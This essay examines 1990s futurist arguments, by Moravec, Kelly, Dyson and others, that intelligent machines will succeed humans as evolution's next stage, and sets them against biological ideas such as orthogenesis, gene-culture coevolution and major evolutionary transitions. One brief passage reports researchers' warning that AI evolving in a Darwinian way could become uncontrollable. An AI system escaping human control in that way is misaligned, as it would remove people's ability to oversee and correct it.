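# Evolutionary progress and the replacement of humans by machines in 1990s futurism

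## Evolutionary progress and machine successors: the background

In the late 1980s and 1990s, a small group of roboticists, computer scientists and technology writers argued that intelligent machines would replace humans as the dominant, or only, intelligent beings on Earth. They presented this replacement, here called machine succession, as the next step of evolution. Their argument drew on evolutionary progressivism, the much older view that evolution moves toward something higher, such as greater complexity or intelligence, and that later forms of life are in some sense better than earlier ones.

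Six texts carried most of the case:

- The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, forecast machines equal to humans within forty years and a "genetic takeover", after which culture would live on in machines without human genes.
- A physicist and a lawyer, J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, expected new organisms of human design, able to reproduce and evolve, within fifty to a hundred years.
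- Artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, answered his own title with a yes, and added that the robots would be humanity's children.
- The first executive editor of *Wired* magazine, Kevin Kelly (1994), in *Out of Control*, described evolution as a process that had changed its own workings several times and would change them again in machines.
- The historian of technology George Dyson (1997), in *Darwin Among the Machines*, suggested that life was arising a second time, in computers and the networks between them.
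- The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), placed biological evolution and computing on one accelerating curve.

None of these seven writers was an evolutionary biologist, but all of them relied on ideas from biology.

### Selection, replicators and culture

Charles Darwin set out natural selection in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Organisms vary, some of the variation is inherited, and some variants leave more offspring than others in the place where they live. Over many generations those variants become common. This process fits organisms to local conditions, which differ from place to place and change over time, so it does not imply general improvement. Populations of the Mexican tetra, a small river fish, have lost their eyes after colonising lightless caves, probably in part because eyes take energy to grow and maintain and are useless in the dark. The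 blind and sighted fish are each suited to their own habitat, and neither is more advanced.

Kelly made a similar point by picturing all the descendants of the first organism as points on the surface of a slowly inflating sphere, whose radius stands for time. Every species alive today is the same distance from the centre, because each has been evolving for the same four billion years. In this picture, humans are no more evolved than most bacteria.

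In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the zoologist Richard Dawkins described selection in terms of the things that persist through it, which he called replicators. A replicator is anything that copies itself, or that something else copies, and whose own nature affects how many copies result. Genes are the standard example. One variant of a human blood gene causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit two copies but gives people who inherit one copy some protection against malaria, so it has become common where malaria is common. Whole organisms are not replicators in this strict sense, because a child resembles its parents without being a copy of either. As Dyson put it, genes replicate but organisms reproduce. The definition of a replicator doesn't require DNA, which is why the general term matters here.

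Dawkins coined the word meme for a unit of culture that spreads as one mind copies it from another, such as a tune that people hum after hearing it once. Cultural evolution is the wider process of change in the knowledge, customs and artefacts that people pass on through learning and records rather than genes. Between about 1200 and 1600, for instance, European merchants and scholars replaced Roman numerals with the Hindu-Arabic ones in use today. The new numerals made arithmetic easier, and people learned them from each other without any change in their genes.

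Culture, unlike genetic evolution, can also pass on what individuals acquire during life. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that organisms inherit such traits, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Farmer and Belin used this example to contrast the two kinds of evolution. Genes do not transmit a stretched neck, muscles built by exercise or wisdom gained over a lifetime. But a person who learns something can teach it, and the pupil can add to it and teach the result, so in that sense culture is Lamarckian. Minsky went further, writing that biologists had spent a century training themselves to avoid talk of goals and of inherited acquired traits, and that the rules might have to change now that people could design systems with explicit plans.

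### Three meanings of progress

People who say that evolution progresses may be claiming any of three things.

People who speak of evolutionary progress may mean only that some feature changes in one direction. For example, the largest animals alive today are far larger than the largest of 600 million years ago, and anyone with suitable fossils can check this without deciding whether larger is better.

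They may mean that organisms get better at a task, but whether this is true can depend on which task one names. Dawkins and his fellow zoologist John Krebs denied that evolution is inherently progressive, yet explained much of the complex machinery of animals by arms races, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. In such a race, cheetahs and gazelles may both come to run faster. If the gazelles keep pace, the cheetahs get better at running but catch no more gazelles than before.

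Or they may mean that value increases, either because later forms are worth more than earlier ones or because the world is better for having them. Measurements of bones or genomes cannot settle this. In 1988, the geneticist Francisco Ayala defined progress as directional change plus improvement by some standard. He argued that whether a change is an improvement is not a scientific question, and recommended that biologists study only the direction.

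Kelly made a similar distinction. He granted that life shows no progress but asked whether it might still have a direction. In answer, he listed seven trends, including increasing complexity, diversity and specialisation, which he expected artificial evolution to share. The evidence for these trends was weaker than the list suggests. Kelly admitted that biologists had no agreed measure of complexity and that no one had systematically checked the fossil record for a rise in it.

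### Progress among the biologists

European scholars ranked living things long before anyone proposed that they evolve. Aristotle put insects low on the scale and animals with blood and live birth high. Medieval writers extended the ladder upward, and Ramon Lull's version of 1305 went on past humans, through the angels, to God. Early evolutionists set this ladder in motion. Lamarck, in 1809, gave every lineage an inherent tendency to become more complex. (The inheritance of acquired traits, for which people now remember him, was a secondary part of his theory.)

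Darwin wrote both for and against the idea that evolution is progressive. In the *Origin* he stated that the later inhabitants of the world had "beaten their predecessors in the race for life" and were to that extent higher in the scale of nature. Near the end of the book he expected bodily and mental endowments to "progress towards perfection". Yet in an 1872 letter to the American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt, he rejected the idea of any innate tendency to progressive development. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Darwin was rejecting an inner drive, whereas the progress he allowed in the *Origin* was mostly a by-product of competition. But he also thought of humans as higher than the barnacles he had studied, and competition does not easily explain that ranking, since it is hard to name a task at which barnacles have fallen behind.

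The English philosopher Herbert Spencer was less hesitant. In *First Principles* (1862) he defined evolution as a change from "incoherent homogeneity" to "coherent heterogeneity", in which the parts of a thing come to differ from and depend on one another. He applied the formula to stars, rock formations, species and societies. In the 1990s Kelly quoted it, and Farmer and Belin built on it, treating Darwinian evolution as a special case of a general tendency of matter to organise itself, and culture as a later, faster case.

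Around the end of the nineteenth century many biologists, especially palaeontologists, favoured orthogenesis, the hypothesis that organisms have an innate tendency to evolve in a definite direction, in the strong versions toward a goal, with natural selection playing little or no part. The zoologist Wilhelm Haacke introduced the term in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularised it five years later. The botanist Carl Nägeli had already written of an "inner perfecting principle". Some supporters were less hopeful and held that a trend could continue after it stopped being useful and drive a species to extinction. The American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn thought that the titanotheres, extinct horned relatives of the horse, had kept evolving in one direction after the change stopped helping them.

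Biologists gave up orthogenesis mainly because the fossil record branched richly where the theory predicted straight lines, and because nobody found a mechanism. The modern synthesis of the 1930s and 1940s, which joined natural selection to genetics, made the lack of a mechanism look fatal, since no known process of heredity could record past trends or steer change toward future ones. In January 1948 Ernst Mayr, as editor of the journal *Evolution*, advised a correspondent to avoid the word "orthogenesis" because so many geneticists took it to imply "some supernatural force". Some lineages do change steadily in one direction for long periods, but sustained selection in that direction, within limits set by how organisms develop, can explain this without an inner drive.

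Many biologists who had stopped using the word "progress" still believed in it. The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse traced the idea through two centuries of evolutionary thought in *Monad to Man* (1996). He also interviewed leading biologists, including Mayr, John Maynard Smith, E. O. Wilson and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould held that the apparent rise in complexity is a by-product of life having started simple. Ruse concluded that the synthesis had turned evolutionary biology into a professional science partly by removing the idea of progress from it. But he also found that some of the most important evolutionists of his own day, including Wilson, still believed in progress. He thought this was because scientists see their own science progress and easily carry the idea over to living things.

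Reviewers questioned parts of this. The philosopher Ron Amundson agreed that Ruse had shown how closely evolution and progress were linked, but thought it debatable whether embarrassment over the link had shaped the discipline. The biologist Michael Ghiselin accused Ruse of neglecting data that contradicted his thesis.

Two years before Ruse's book, Kelly reported that the death of progress was nearly official in the study of evolution. None of the textbooks he checked had "trends" or "direction" in the index. Both men may well have been right, since interviews can bring out private beliefs that biologists would not teach in a textbook. A futurist of the 1990s who described evolution as a climb therefore shared that view with some biologists, but could not cite it as an established result.

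### The succession argument

Put together, the six texts yield an argument in five steps:

1. Direction: over the long run, evolution leads toward greater complexity and intelligence.
2. Continuity: culture and technology carry on the same process by faster means.
3. Carrier: intelligent machines will be the next to carry it, in the place of human beings.
4. Inevitability: this will happen whatever people choose to do.
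5. Value: it is good that it should happen.

This argument is a reconstruction. None of the writers set it out in this form, and not all of them accepted every step. The steps also need different kinds of support. The direction step is a question for palaeontologists, and the continuity step depends on how alike genetic and cultural change are. The carrier step is largely a forecast about engineering. The inevitability step depends on economics and politics, and in particular on whether steering (deliberate effort to slow, stop or redirect a technology) can work. The value step is an ethical claim, and anyone who makes it has to explain why what comes next should also be better.

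Because the steps are separate, a person can accept some and reject others, as the futurists did. Kelly rejected the idea of an evolutionary ladder with humans at the top but still accepted that evolution has trends. He held that Lamarckian cultural evolution "took over" once intelligence appeared, and that self-programming robots were part of a further change. Minsky disliked speaking of "us" and "them". He expected people to replace their bodies and brains piece by piece until they had made themselves into machines, so in his version the machine successors would in a sense still be the people they replaced.

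Farmer and Belin thought economic incentives made artificial life unavoidable. In their view, it could become humanity's most beautiful creation or the ugliest disaster on Earth, depending on how people shaped it. Moravec wrote of a tide of cultural change that would sweep the human race away. He also wrote of people choosing to guide evolution with the partial foresight they had gained.

Someone who sees no direction in the history of life can still expect machines to displace people, because machines become cheaper and more capable. Someone can also expect machines to succeed humans and be appalled by it. The novelist Samuel Butler took that position, at least in jest, in the 1863 essay from which Dyson borrowed his title. Writing four years after the *Origin*, Butler argued that people were building machines that would succeed them, and he called for war to the death against the machines.

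## Moravec's genetic takeover: culture overtaking genes

Moravec believed that one kind of life had already replaced another, near the beginning of life on Earth. He drew this precedent from the Glasgow chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed in 1966 that the first hereditary material was clay. On this view, DNA and its chemical relatives at first helped the clay and later replaced it. Cairns-Smith called the change a genetic takeover and used the phrase in the title of a 1982 book.

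Moravec applied the phrase "genetic takeover" to human culture. He presented the idea in September 1987 at the first workshop on artificial life, the study and making of systems, mostly computer programs, that reproduce, vary and evolve. He published it in *Human Culture* (1989), subtitled "A Genetic Takeover Underway", and made the same case at book length in *Mind Children*.

### Clay before genes

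Clay forms when water weathers rock and the dissolved minerals crystallise into stacks of thin sheets. The crystals usually have some atoms of one metal where another belongs, and each new sheet tends to repeat the pattern of these defects in the sheet beneath it. When a crystal breaks, the pieces can seed new crystals with the same pattern. Cairns-Smith thought that clay could in theory store information about as densely as DNA.

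Selection could then act on the patterns. *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a web page on the chemist's place in popular science, quotes Dawkins's imagined example of a clay that happens to dam the streams where it settles. The pool behind the dam dries out, the wind carries off the dust, and some of it lands in other streams and seeds more dam-making clay.

Next, some patterns help to form organic molecules that benefit the clay, perhaps by giving it a protective coat. The molecules become more elaborate until one kind, a nucleic acid (the family that includes RNA and DNA), can copy itself. *The Origin of Life*, a personal website about the hypothesis, points out that a single organism then has two hereditary materials for a time. The newer material gradually takes over more of the clay's functions, and eventually organisms do better without the clay.

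The hypothesis was in fashion when Moravec adopted it. In John Updike's novel *Roger's Version* (1986), a character announces that clay is the answer. Hazen (2005) opened a chapter of *Genesis*, his book on the origin of life, with that passage. *Roots of clay for family tree?* (1987), a Science Musings column from the June before the workshop, reported "increasing support" for it among biologists and chemists.

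The clay hypothesis has not held up well since. In 2007 the chemist Bart Kahr and colleagues tested the copying step, using crystals of potassium hydrogen phthalate in place of clay. They split crystals whose flaws they had mapped, grew new crystals from the pieces and compared the two. The new crystals inherited the originals' flaws but also picked up so many others that they could not pass information on reliably. Most researchers now think that RNA was the first hereditary material, or at least an early one, though minerals may have helped to assemble it.

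Even so, a takeover may have happened, because RNA very probably carried heredity before DNA did. In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, the University of Maine researchers Waring and Wood treat that change as the best-studied case of one inheritance system replacing another. It is an awkward precedent for Moravec, though. In their account, DNA probably prevailed because it is more stable and so stores information better, whereas Moravec expected culture to prevail because it changes faster. RNA also remains in every living cell, where it carries instructions from the genes to the protein-making machinery and does much of the work inside that machinery.

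### From genes to libraries to machines

For most of the history of life, organisms passed on nearly everything through their genes. Humans also came to rely on knowledge stored outside their genes, at first only in their nervous systems and later in libraries and computers. Moravec held that inventions of the last thousand years or so, beginning with movable type, had greatly sped up the flow of this knowledge and therefore its evolution. A printer could produce hundreds of copies of a long book in the months a scribe needed to copy it once by hand, so a correction or a new idea reached more people sooner, and more of them could improve on it.

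At this stage culture still needs people, for example to write and repair the books in a library. But Moravec thought that machines were doing more of this upkeep every year, and he expected them eventually to know enough to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. The takeover would then be complete. DNA would be "out of a job", because culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

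He also thought that genes and minds had always been in conflict. When people die, their genes usually survive in new combinations in children and other relatives, but much of what they have learned is lost. Moravec called this process "devastating for our other half", so in his account culture could benefit from no longer depending on the body.

A decade later, in *Escape Velocity*, Moravec (1998) contrasted a village with Manhattan and a stone axe with a microprocessor. He wrote that people had evolved for the village, and that culture had produced the city much too fast for their biology to keep up. He was not surprised that many people were uncomfortable in the city.

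The early steps of Moravec's argument are well documented. People store far more knowledge outside their genes than they once did, and they revise it faster. The claim that machines will one day sustain themselves is a forecast, and without it the argument shows extensive cultural change but not a takeover.

### Copying and reconstructing

In Cairns-Smith's hypothesis, nucleic acid could replace clay because it was also a hereditary material and copied itself accurately enough for selection to build on. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* recounts Dawkins's 1983 argument that life elsewhere would also evolve on Darwinian principles, possibly with replicators other than genes. Dawkins offered the meme as an example of such a replicator on Earth.

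Most of culture probably does not work this way. Dawkins admitted in *The Selfish Gene* that ideas, unlike genes, seem to change and blend as people pass them on. Waring and Wood go further and hold that people do not copy or transmit cultural memories at all. Someone who learns to tie a knot watches another person's hands and works out how to do the same, and no pattern of neural connections passes from one brain to the other.

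Culture also mutates far more often than DNA. A given letter of human DNA changes about once in two billion years. Waring and Wood put the mutation rate for culture at 11 per cent, a figure from a study of information spreading through social networks. If each round of copying changed 11 per cent of copies, fewer than a third would be unaltered after ten rounds.

Dawkins answered this objection in 1999, in his foreword to Susan Blackmore's *The Meme Machine*. In his example, a child copies a drawing of a Chinese junk, a second child copies the copy, and so on down a line of twenty. The drawing will drift until nobody recognises it. But if each child teaches the next to fold a junk out of paper, the last junk may be as good as the first. The children are passing on instructions, such as folding the corners to the middle, and a child who folds clumsily can still teach the correct fold.

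Computer files are even closer to genes. Computers can check digital copies against the original and correct the errors, so the thousandth copy of a program is normally identical to the first. This helps Moravec's argument, because the part of culture he expected to replace humans is the part people can copy most exactly.

Culture can also evolve without exact copying. In 2002 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd used mathematical models to show that a population can accumulate useful knowledge even if its members copy poorly. For example, if learners tend to adopt whatever most people around them do, many individual mistakes cancel out. The lack of discrete memes therefore doesn't undermine the claim that culture evolves quickly, but it does count against treating culture as a second genome ready to take over from the first.

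### What machines would need to reproduce

A bacterium in warm broth can copy itself in about twenty minutes. It takes energy and materials from the broth and already contains all the tools it needs. A computer program can be copied much faster, but only on hardware that people have built and supply with electricity.

In 1980 a NASA summer study examined what a factory on the Moon would need to build another factory. The participants proposed a seed of about 100 tonnes of solar-powered equipment that would dig up and refine lunar soil, then make parts and assemble them. Much of their work concerned closure, the share of its own parts that a factory can make. Some of the hardest parts to make, such as electronic components, would come from Earth at first.

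To reproduce without people, a lineage of machines would have to run a large part of an industrial economy. Even a factory that made 99 per cent of its own parts would depend on others for the rest. The RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer designed to copy itself, can print many of its plastic pieces, but a person has to buy the motors and circuit boards and assemble the new printer. Advanced microchips are far harder to make. The machines that print their circuits contain more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in several countries, and each supplier needs its own materials, power and equipment.

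Moravec could have replied that machines could also work in mines and chip factories, since he expected artificial counterparts for virtually every human function, physical as well as mental. This makes the takeover possible in principle, but the case for it then depends on what robots will be able to do, and the past speed of cultural change is little evidence about that.

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, writes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that present AI systems do not reproduce in this sense. Developers retrain and update large language models, so a new version can keep improvements made to the previous one. Rainey likens this to Lamarckian inheritance and says such systems persist without having descendants. He makes a similar point about tools, language and customs, which have changed the course of human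 evolution but still depend on the populations that sustain them.

Rainey also describes cells that escaped from an organism and founded their own lineage. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as the cells of a single animal, and now spread from devil to devil and evolve as a separate population. They are perhaps the nearest thing in nature to the machines Moravec imagined, but they still depend on devils and would die out with them.

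### Two systems of inheritance

Two years before Moravec's talk, Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson published *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), a founding work of the theory of gene-culture coevolution. They treated genes and culture as two systems of inheritance, each affecting how the other evolves. In this theory, culture can change much faster than genes without displacing them, and may even cause genes to evolve more.

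Milk is the standard example. Most mammals, and most humans, lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after infancy. Once people in some regions began to keep dairy animals, adults there who could still digest milk had an advantage, and the genetic variants responsible became common. Waring and Wood list other likely cases, including the shortening of part of the human gut after people began to cook, and the growth of the brain as there was more worth learning.

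The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued for the common view that a single genetic change made modern human culture possible. In reply, *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility that cultural innovation caused changes in the genome rather than resulting from them.

Waring and Wood use a version of the breeder's equation, a standard tool of genetics, to explain why culture is the faster system:

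ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is how much a trait changes per unit of time. S is the strength of selection on the trait, h² is the share of its variation that is inherited, and G is the length of a generation. For genes, G is the age at which people have children. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which may be only seconds.

If S is 2 and h² is 0.5 in both systems, the trait changes by one unit per generation. With a genetic generation of 25 years, that is 0.04 units a year. If people pass the trait on a year after learning it, it changes by one unit a year, 25 times as fast.

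The equation gives a reason to expect culture to solve many problems first, but it doesn't show that genes stop mattering. Waring and Wood argued for that further claim in *BioScience* in 2025, and their argument comes closer to Moravec than anything in Boyd and Richerson's milk example. They argue that when culture solves a problem quickly enough, selection has no chance to solve it genetically, which they call preemption. For example, surgeons deliver babies who would once have died, and glasses correct eyesight that selection might otherwise have improved.

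They divide the history of human inheritance into three stages. Genes first evolved to make culture possible, then genes and culture adapted to each other, and finally culture began to preempt genetic change. They estimate that humans recently entered the third stage. An earlier review, Waring and Wood's *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, concluded that culture was increasingly bypassing genetic evolution.

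To measure the shift, they propose dividing the share of variation between people that culture explains by the share that culture and genes explain together. If culture explained 60 per cent of the variation in some trait and genes explained 20 per cent, the index would be 60/80, or 0.75. At the end of the transition it would be close to 1.

But the index covers only the differences between people. Genes give everyone lungs, so having lungs adds almost nothing to the variation, and the index could reach 1 in a population that would die at once without DNA. Waring and Wood's transition could therefore be complete without bringing Moravec's any closer.

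Their evidence is also weaker than some of their language suggests. "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast", Wood told the University of Maine, in *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*. Yet they acknowledge in the preprint of their paper that genes still play an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits. They rely mainly on examples to place humanity in the third stage, and were still planning long-term data collection when the paper came out. Even their examples show genes responding to culture. A daughter born by caesarean is more likely to need one herself, because the operation has relaxed selection against the traits that make birth difficult.

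Waring and Wood support Moravec's claim that culture has become the main way humans adapt, but disagree with him about who benefits. In their account, human groups do, through shared schools, hospitals and laws. In the far future, these groups might become so integrated that they resemble single organisms. Genes would still hold the design of the human body, but culture would govern what happened to it. Waring and Wood deny that this future is inevitable, and do not claim that it would be morally better.

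### Rebelling against replicators

*The Selfish Gene* hinted at Moravec's thesis in 1976. Dawkins mentioned Cairns-Smith's clay and tentatively suggested that memes might now be starting another takeover. He noted that memes can spread even when they harm the genes of the people who hold them. The idea of a celibate priesthood, for example, can last for centuries if priests keep teaching it, even though a gene for celibacy would soon die out.

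Dawkins drew a different conclusion from Moravec's. He wrote that humans have conscious foresight and that they alone can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators", by which he meant memes as well as genes. In notes to the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, he gave contraception as a small, everyday example. Genes built brains that enjoy sex because sex led to children, and people now deliberately separate the two.

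Dawkins claimed that people can rebel against their genes and memes. Blackmore objected that the human mind is itself a product of genes and memes, so there is no separate self to rebel. But Dawkins's claim doesn't require a separate self. Contraception shows that a brain can pursue aims that do nothing for the genes that built it, and people have also abandoned customs that once spread widely, such as duelling. This suggests that how well a replicator spreads does not determine what people will do about it.

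### Transitions without a law

John Maynard Smith and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry gave Moravec's analogy a firmer basis in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They studied a handful of changes in how life was organised. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* lists among these the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, the change from RNA to DNA, the origin of complex cells, and the change from primate to human societies. After many of these transitions, units that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of something larger.

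The two biologists also stressed changes in how organisms store and transmit information, and counted language as a new system of inheritance. Like DNA, language combines a small set of elements into an unlimited number of messages. Leading evolutionists therefore came to share Moravec's claim that culture is a second hereditary system, comparable in importance to the genetic one.

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not share Moravec's confidence about what follows. They saw no general law behind the transitions, several of which seem to have occurred only once. Life could have remained at the bacterial stage, and bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without becoming anything else. In *The Origins of Life* (1999), a version of the book for general readers, they asked whether electronic devices might learn to replicate and replace the life forms that had made them, and said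 they did not know.

Biologists disagree about whether humans have already gone through a major evolutionary transition. Some of the proposals in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to a collection of papers, date the decisive step to more than half a million years ago, when small bands joined into tribes with distinct cultures. Stephen Stearns has suggested that humans may be stalled partway through a transition. Szathmáry himself concluded in 2015 that human groups are too fluid for a major transition in the purely biological sense. This disagreement makes the framework a poor guide to the date or nature of the next transition.

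### Humans and AI as one individual

In September 2025 Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg applied this framework to AI in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its opening paragraphs, which Bownds (2025) reprinted on his blog under the same title, describe a worldwide AI system that does not replicate but becomes part of how people learn, decide and work together. Selection might then act on humans and AI as a single unit. Humans would provide energy and reproduction, and AI would be the informational hub, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025).

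In this scenario, culture moves further into machines, as Moravec expected, and may come to direct much of human life from there. But it still depends on human bodies, which remain the only part of the system that reproduces.

Heredity is the difficult part, because selection cannot adapt a combination of human and machine unless its offspring resemble it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, offered a simple solution in which each child would receive a device loaded with algorithms from the parents' devices, and so would inherit from both the human and the machine. His 2026 paper adds the example of companies, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily have offspring. A company could encode its routines and decisions in an AI system. If copies of that system founded and staffed new companies, these would resemble the first much as children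 resemble their parents.

Rainey comes closest to Moravec where the same paper considers AI systems that reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own. Even there, he is mainly interested in how humans and AI might form partnerships, though he expects conflicts of interest between them. In the institute's summary, he and Hochberg warn that AI evolving in a Darwinian way could become unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable.

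All of this is speculative, as its proponents acknowledge, and they treat the outcome as open. *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2025) reports that they want researchers to study past transitions so that people can steer this one and keep their agency. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that a combination of humans and AI might evolve as one individual without having one mind. Moravec, by contrast, expected the machines that succeeded humans to be thinking beings in their own right.

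Rainey argues that humans could end up in the position of mitochondria. Complex cells arose when one microbe began living with another. The descendants of one partner became the nucleus, which controls the cell, while those of the other became mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Evolutionary theory, he says, does not guarantee that the lineage that starts such a partnership will end up in charge of it. Even in that position, humans would still be essential to the whole, unlike in Moravec's takeover.

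## Artificial life as the next form of life: Farmer and Belin, Kelly and Dyson

Moravec expected that machines would be able to maintain and copy themselves without people, and Farmer and Belin thought such machines would be alive. They wrote their paper for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday. Gell-Mann had asked the speakers what people ought to be thinking about but were not properly aware of, and Farmer and Belin answered that humans would probably create new living organisms within a century. The paper was published in 1991 in *Artificial Life II*, the proceedings of the second workshop on artificial life.

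### What counts as alive

Biologists have only one kind of life to study, so they cannot easily tell which of its features all life must have. Farmer and Belin listed eight properties of life and admitted that the list was incomplete and imprecise. A living thing is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter, since a body replaces most of its cells many times. It reproduces, or its relatives do (mules are alive but sterile). It stores a description of itself, draws matter and energy from its surroundings, and responds to changes in them. Its parts depend on one another, it keeps working after small disturbances, and its lineage can evolve. Farmer and Belin treated life as a matter of degree, so something could have most of these properties and be partly alive.

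Computer viruses came close to qualifying as life. A virus is a pattern in a computer's memory that copies itself and runs on its host's electricity. In autumn 1988, one such program brought computers at many American universities and national laboratories to a standstill. But viruses were not robust, because a random change almost always destroyed them, and they could not evolve on their own, because they changed mainly when programmers rewrote them.

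Other candidates for artificial life had similar weaknesses. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself from a description and a supply of parts. Chris Langton, who organised the artificial life workshops, had found patterns on a computer grid that copied themselves and competed for space. In a simulation called VENUS, simple self-copying programs arose from partly random starting conditions. All of these either were too fragile to survive small changes or had not evolved beyond a fairly simple level. Farmer and Belin thought that making such patterns robust enough to grow more complex was probably the field's central problem.

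### Evolution by design

They assumed that a brain has about ten billion neurons, each handling about a hundred bits a second. Computing power had grown roughly a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate they expected computers to match the brain by about 2025. Even if the estimate was wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by only twenty years. They also thought that life needed far less computing power than a brain, and that the computers of 1990 might already be able to simulate the essential information processing of a bacterium.

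The hardware forecast was therefore fairly secure, but the software mattered more, and someone still had to write programs that could survive damage, learn, and add to themselves. Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the twenty-first century if a few conceptual breakthroughs were enough. If it required a long series of small discoveries, it could take much longer.

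Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to evolve extremely fast once it arrived, because its makers could pass on improvements deliberately. In their version of Lamarck's giraffe, the animal decides that its offspring would do better with longer necks and edits their genes. People already do something similar when they revise the blueprint of a car. Machines that understood their own blueprints could revise them without waiting for a lucky mutation.

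An experiment by David Ackley and Michael Littman, researchers at the telephone laboratory Bellcore, gives this some support. As *Out of Control* describes it, they ran about a million small programs, 64 on each of 16,000 processors, all working on the same problem. Each program had a working copy of its code that could change during its lifetime. In the Darwinian run, successful programs passed on the code they had inherited, while in the Lamarckian run they passed on the improved working copy. On the complicated problems the researchers tried, the Lamarckian run found solutions almost twice as good as those from the Darwinian run.

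But a program of this kind has an advantage over animals, because its genes and its body are the same code. In an animal, many genes affect the neck and most of them also affect something else, so an engineer has to work out which changes would lengthen the neck without doing harm. Farmer and Belin recognised this problem and mentioned pigs that had developed serious health problems after engineers altered them to produce better meat.

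Ackley also found that a designer can improve individuals without helping their lineage. He edited the genes of creatures that had evolved in a simulated world, and the edited creatures scored higher than any before them. But their populations stayed smaller than those of the unedited creatures, and he doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. Design may well make evolution faster, as Farmer and Belin argued, but it does not always help a lineage last longer.

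### Kelly's seven trends

Kelly also believed that evolution could run in machines, and he wanted to know where it would go. His answer was the seven trends in *Out of Control*:

- Irreversibility: lineages seldom go back to an earlier way of life, and life seldom abandons a habitat once it has settled there.
- Complexity: simple organisms came first and complicated ones later.
- Diversity: more species are alive today than ever before.
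- Numbers: there are more individuals, especially if one counts a beehive as an individual as well as each bee in it.
- Specialisation: animals and plants split into varieties that depend on narrower niches.
- Codependency: organisms come to rely less on rock and water and more on each other. A parasite in an animal's gut may never touch anything that isn't alive.
- Evolvability: lineages get better at producing useful variation. Dawkins suggested that the first segmented animal was no great success itself but had descendants that were unusually good at evolving.

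Kelly reported serious objections to two of these. Gould had studied accounts of the Burgess Shale, a bed of soft-bodied fossils about 500 million years old, and argued that animals then had more basic body plans than they do now. Since then the number of species has grown, but they are variations on fewer designs. Kelly compared this to the way a hammer differs more from a saw than one kind of electric saw does from another. By this account, whether diversity has risen depends on whether one counts species or body plans.

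Kelly also answered Gould's view that complexity seems to rise only because life started simple. He asked why, in that case, life had not stopped at bacteria and produced millions more kinds of them. But most lineages did remain microscopic, and a few can become complex without any pressure pushing all of them toward complexity.

Kelly's list of seven trends doesn't include intelligence. A lineage could become more specialised and more dependent on other organisms, as many parasites have, while losing most of its nervous system. Even if all seven trends are real, they don't establish the first step of the succession argument, which is that evolution leads to intelligence in particular.

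### The tape and the sandbox

Gould had compared the history of life to a video tape and argued that if we rewound it and let events unfold again, the result would be unrecognisable. In *Out of Control*, Kelly proposed playing the existing tape backwards instead. A viewer would see millions of species merge into one another, many animals shrink, and life dwindle to a single speck that mostly copied itself. The beginning and end look so different that life must at least have a direction in time.

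This is true but proves little, because a film of a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water also looks odd in reverse, even though each ink particle is equally likely to move in any direction.

Kelly also replied to Gould with an experiment. Gould had compared evolution to water dripping onto a broad, gentle slope, where the first channels form at random and determine where the later valleys go. Kelly tried this repeatedly in a sandbox and always got gentle gullies, never arches or volcanic cones. He concluded that nobody can predict the first species, but that the material constrains what follows and so makes it somewhat predictable.

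This counts against anyone who thinks evolution could produce anything, but Gould had already granted that the slope gives the water a preferred direction. The relevant disagreement is over whether intelligence is like the gullies, which form every time, or like the exact path of one gully, which varies, and playing with sand can't settle it.

Kelly described the trends he saw in evolution as tendencies with many exceptions. He noted, for example, that the supposed rule that animals grow larger over time holds in only about two-thirds of known cases. He also thought nobody knew whether different starting points would lead to similar forms of life. In *Out of Control* he suggested that researchers could find out through experiments with artificial evolution.

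### Dyson's two origins

Dyson took his model of artificial life from his father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, who thought life on Earth had probably begun twice. On this hypothesis, the first creatures had a metabolism but could not copy themselves exactly, so they split into offspring that only roughly resembled them. Molecules that could copy themselves exactly appeared separately, perhaps as parasites on those creatures, and the two eventually combined into the modern cell.

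Dyson saw the same two halves in computing, with computers and their electricity supply as a kind of metabolism and the programs that spread through them as replicators. The comparison suits programs better than machines, because people have to build every computer, whereas the first creatures in his father's theory reproduced without help, if only roughly.

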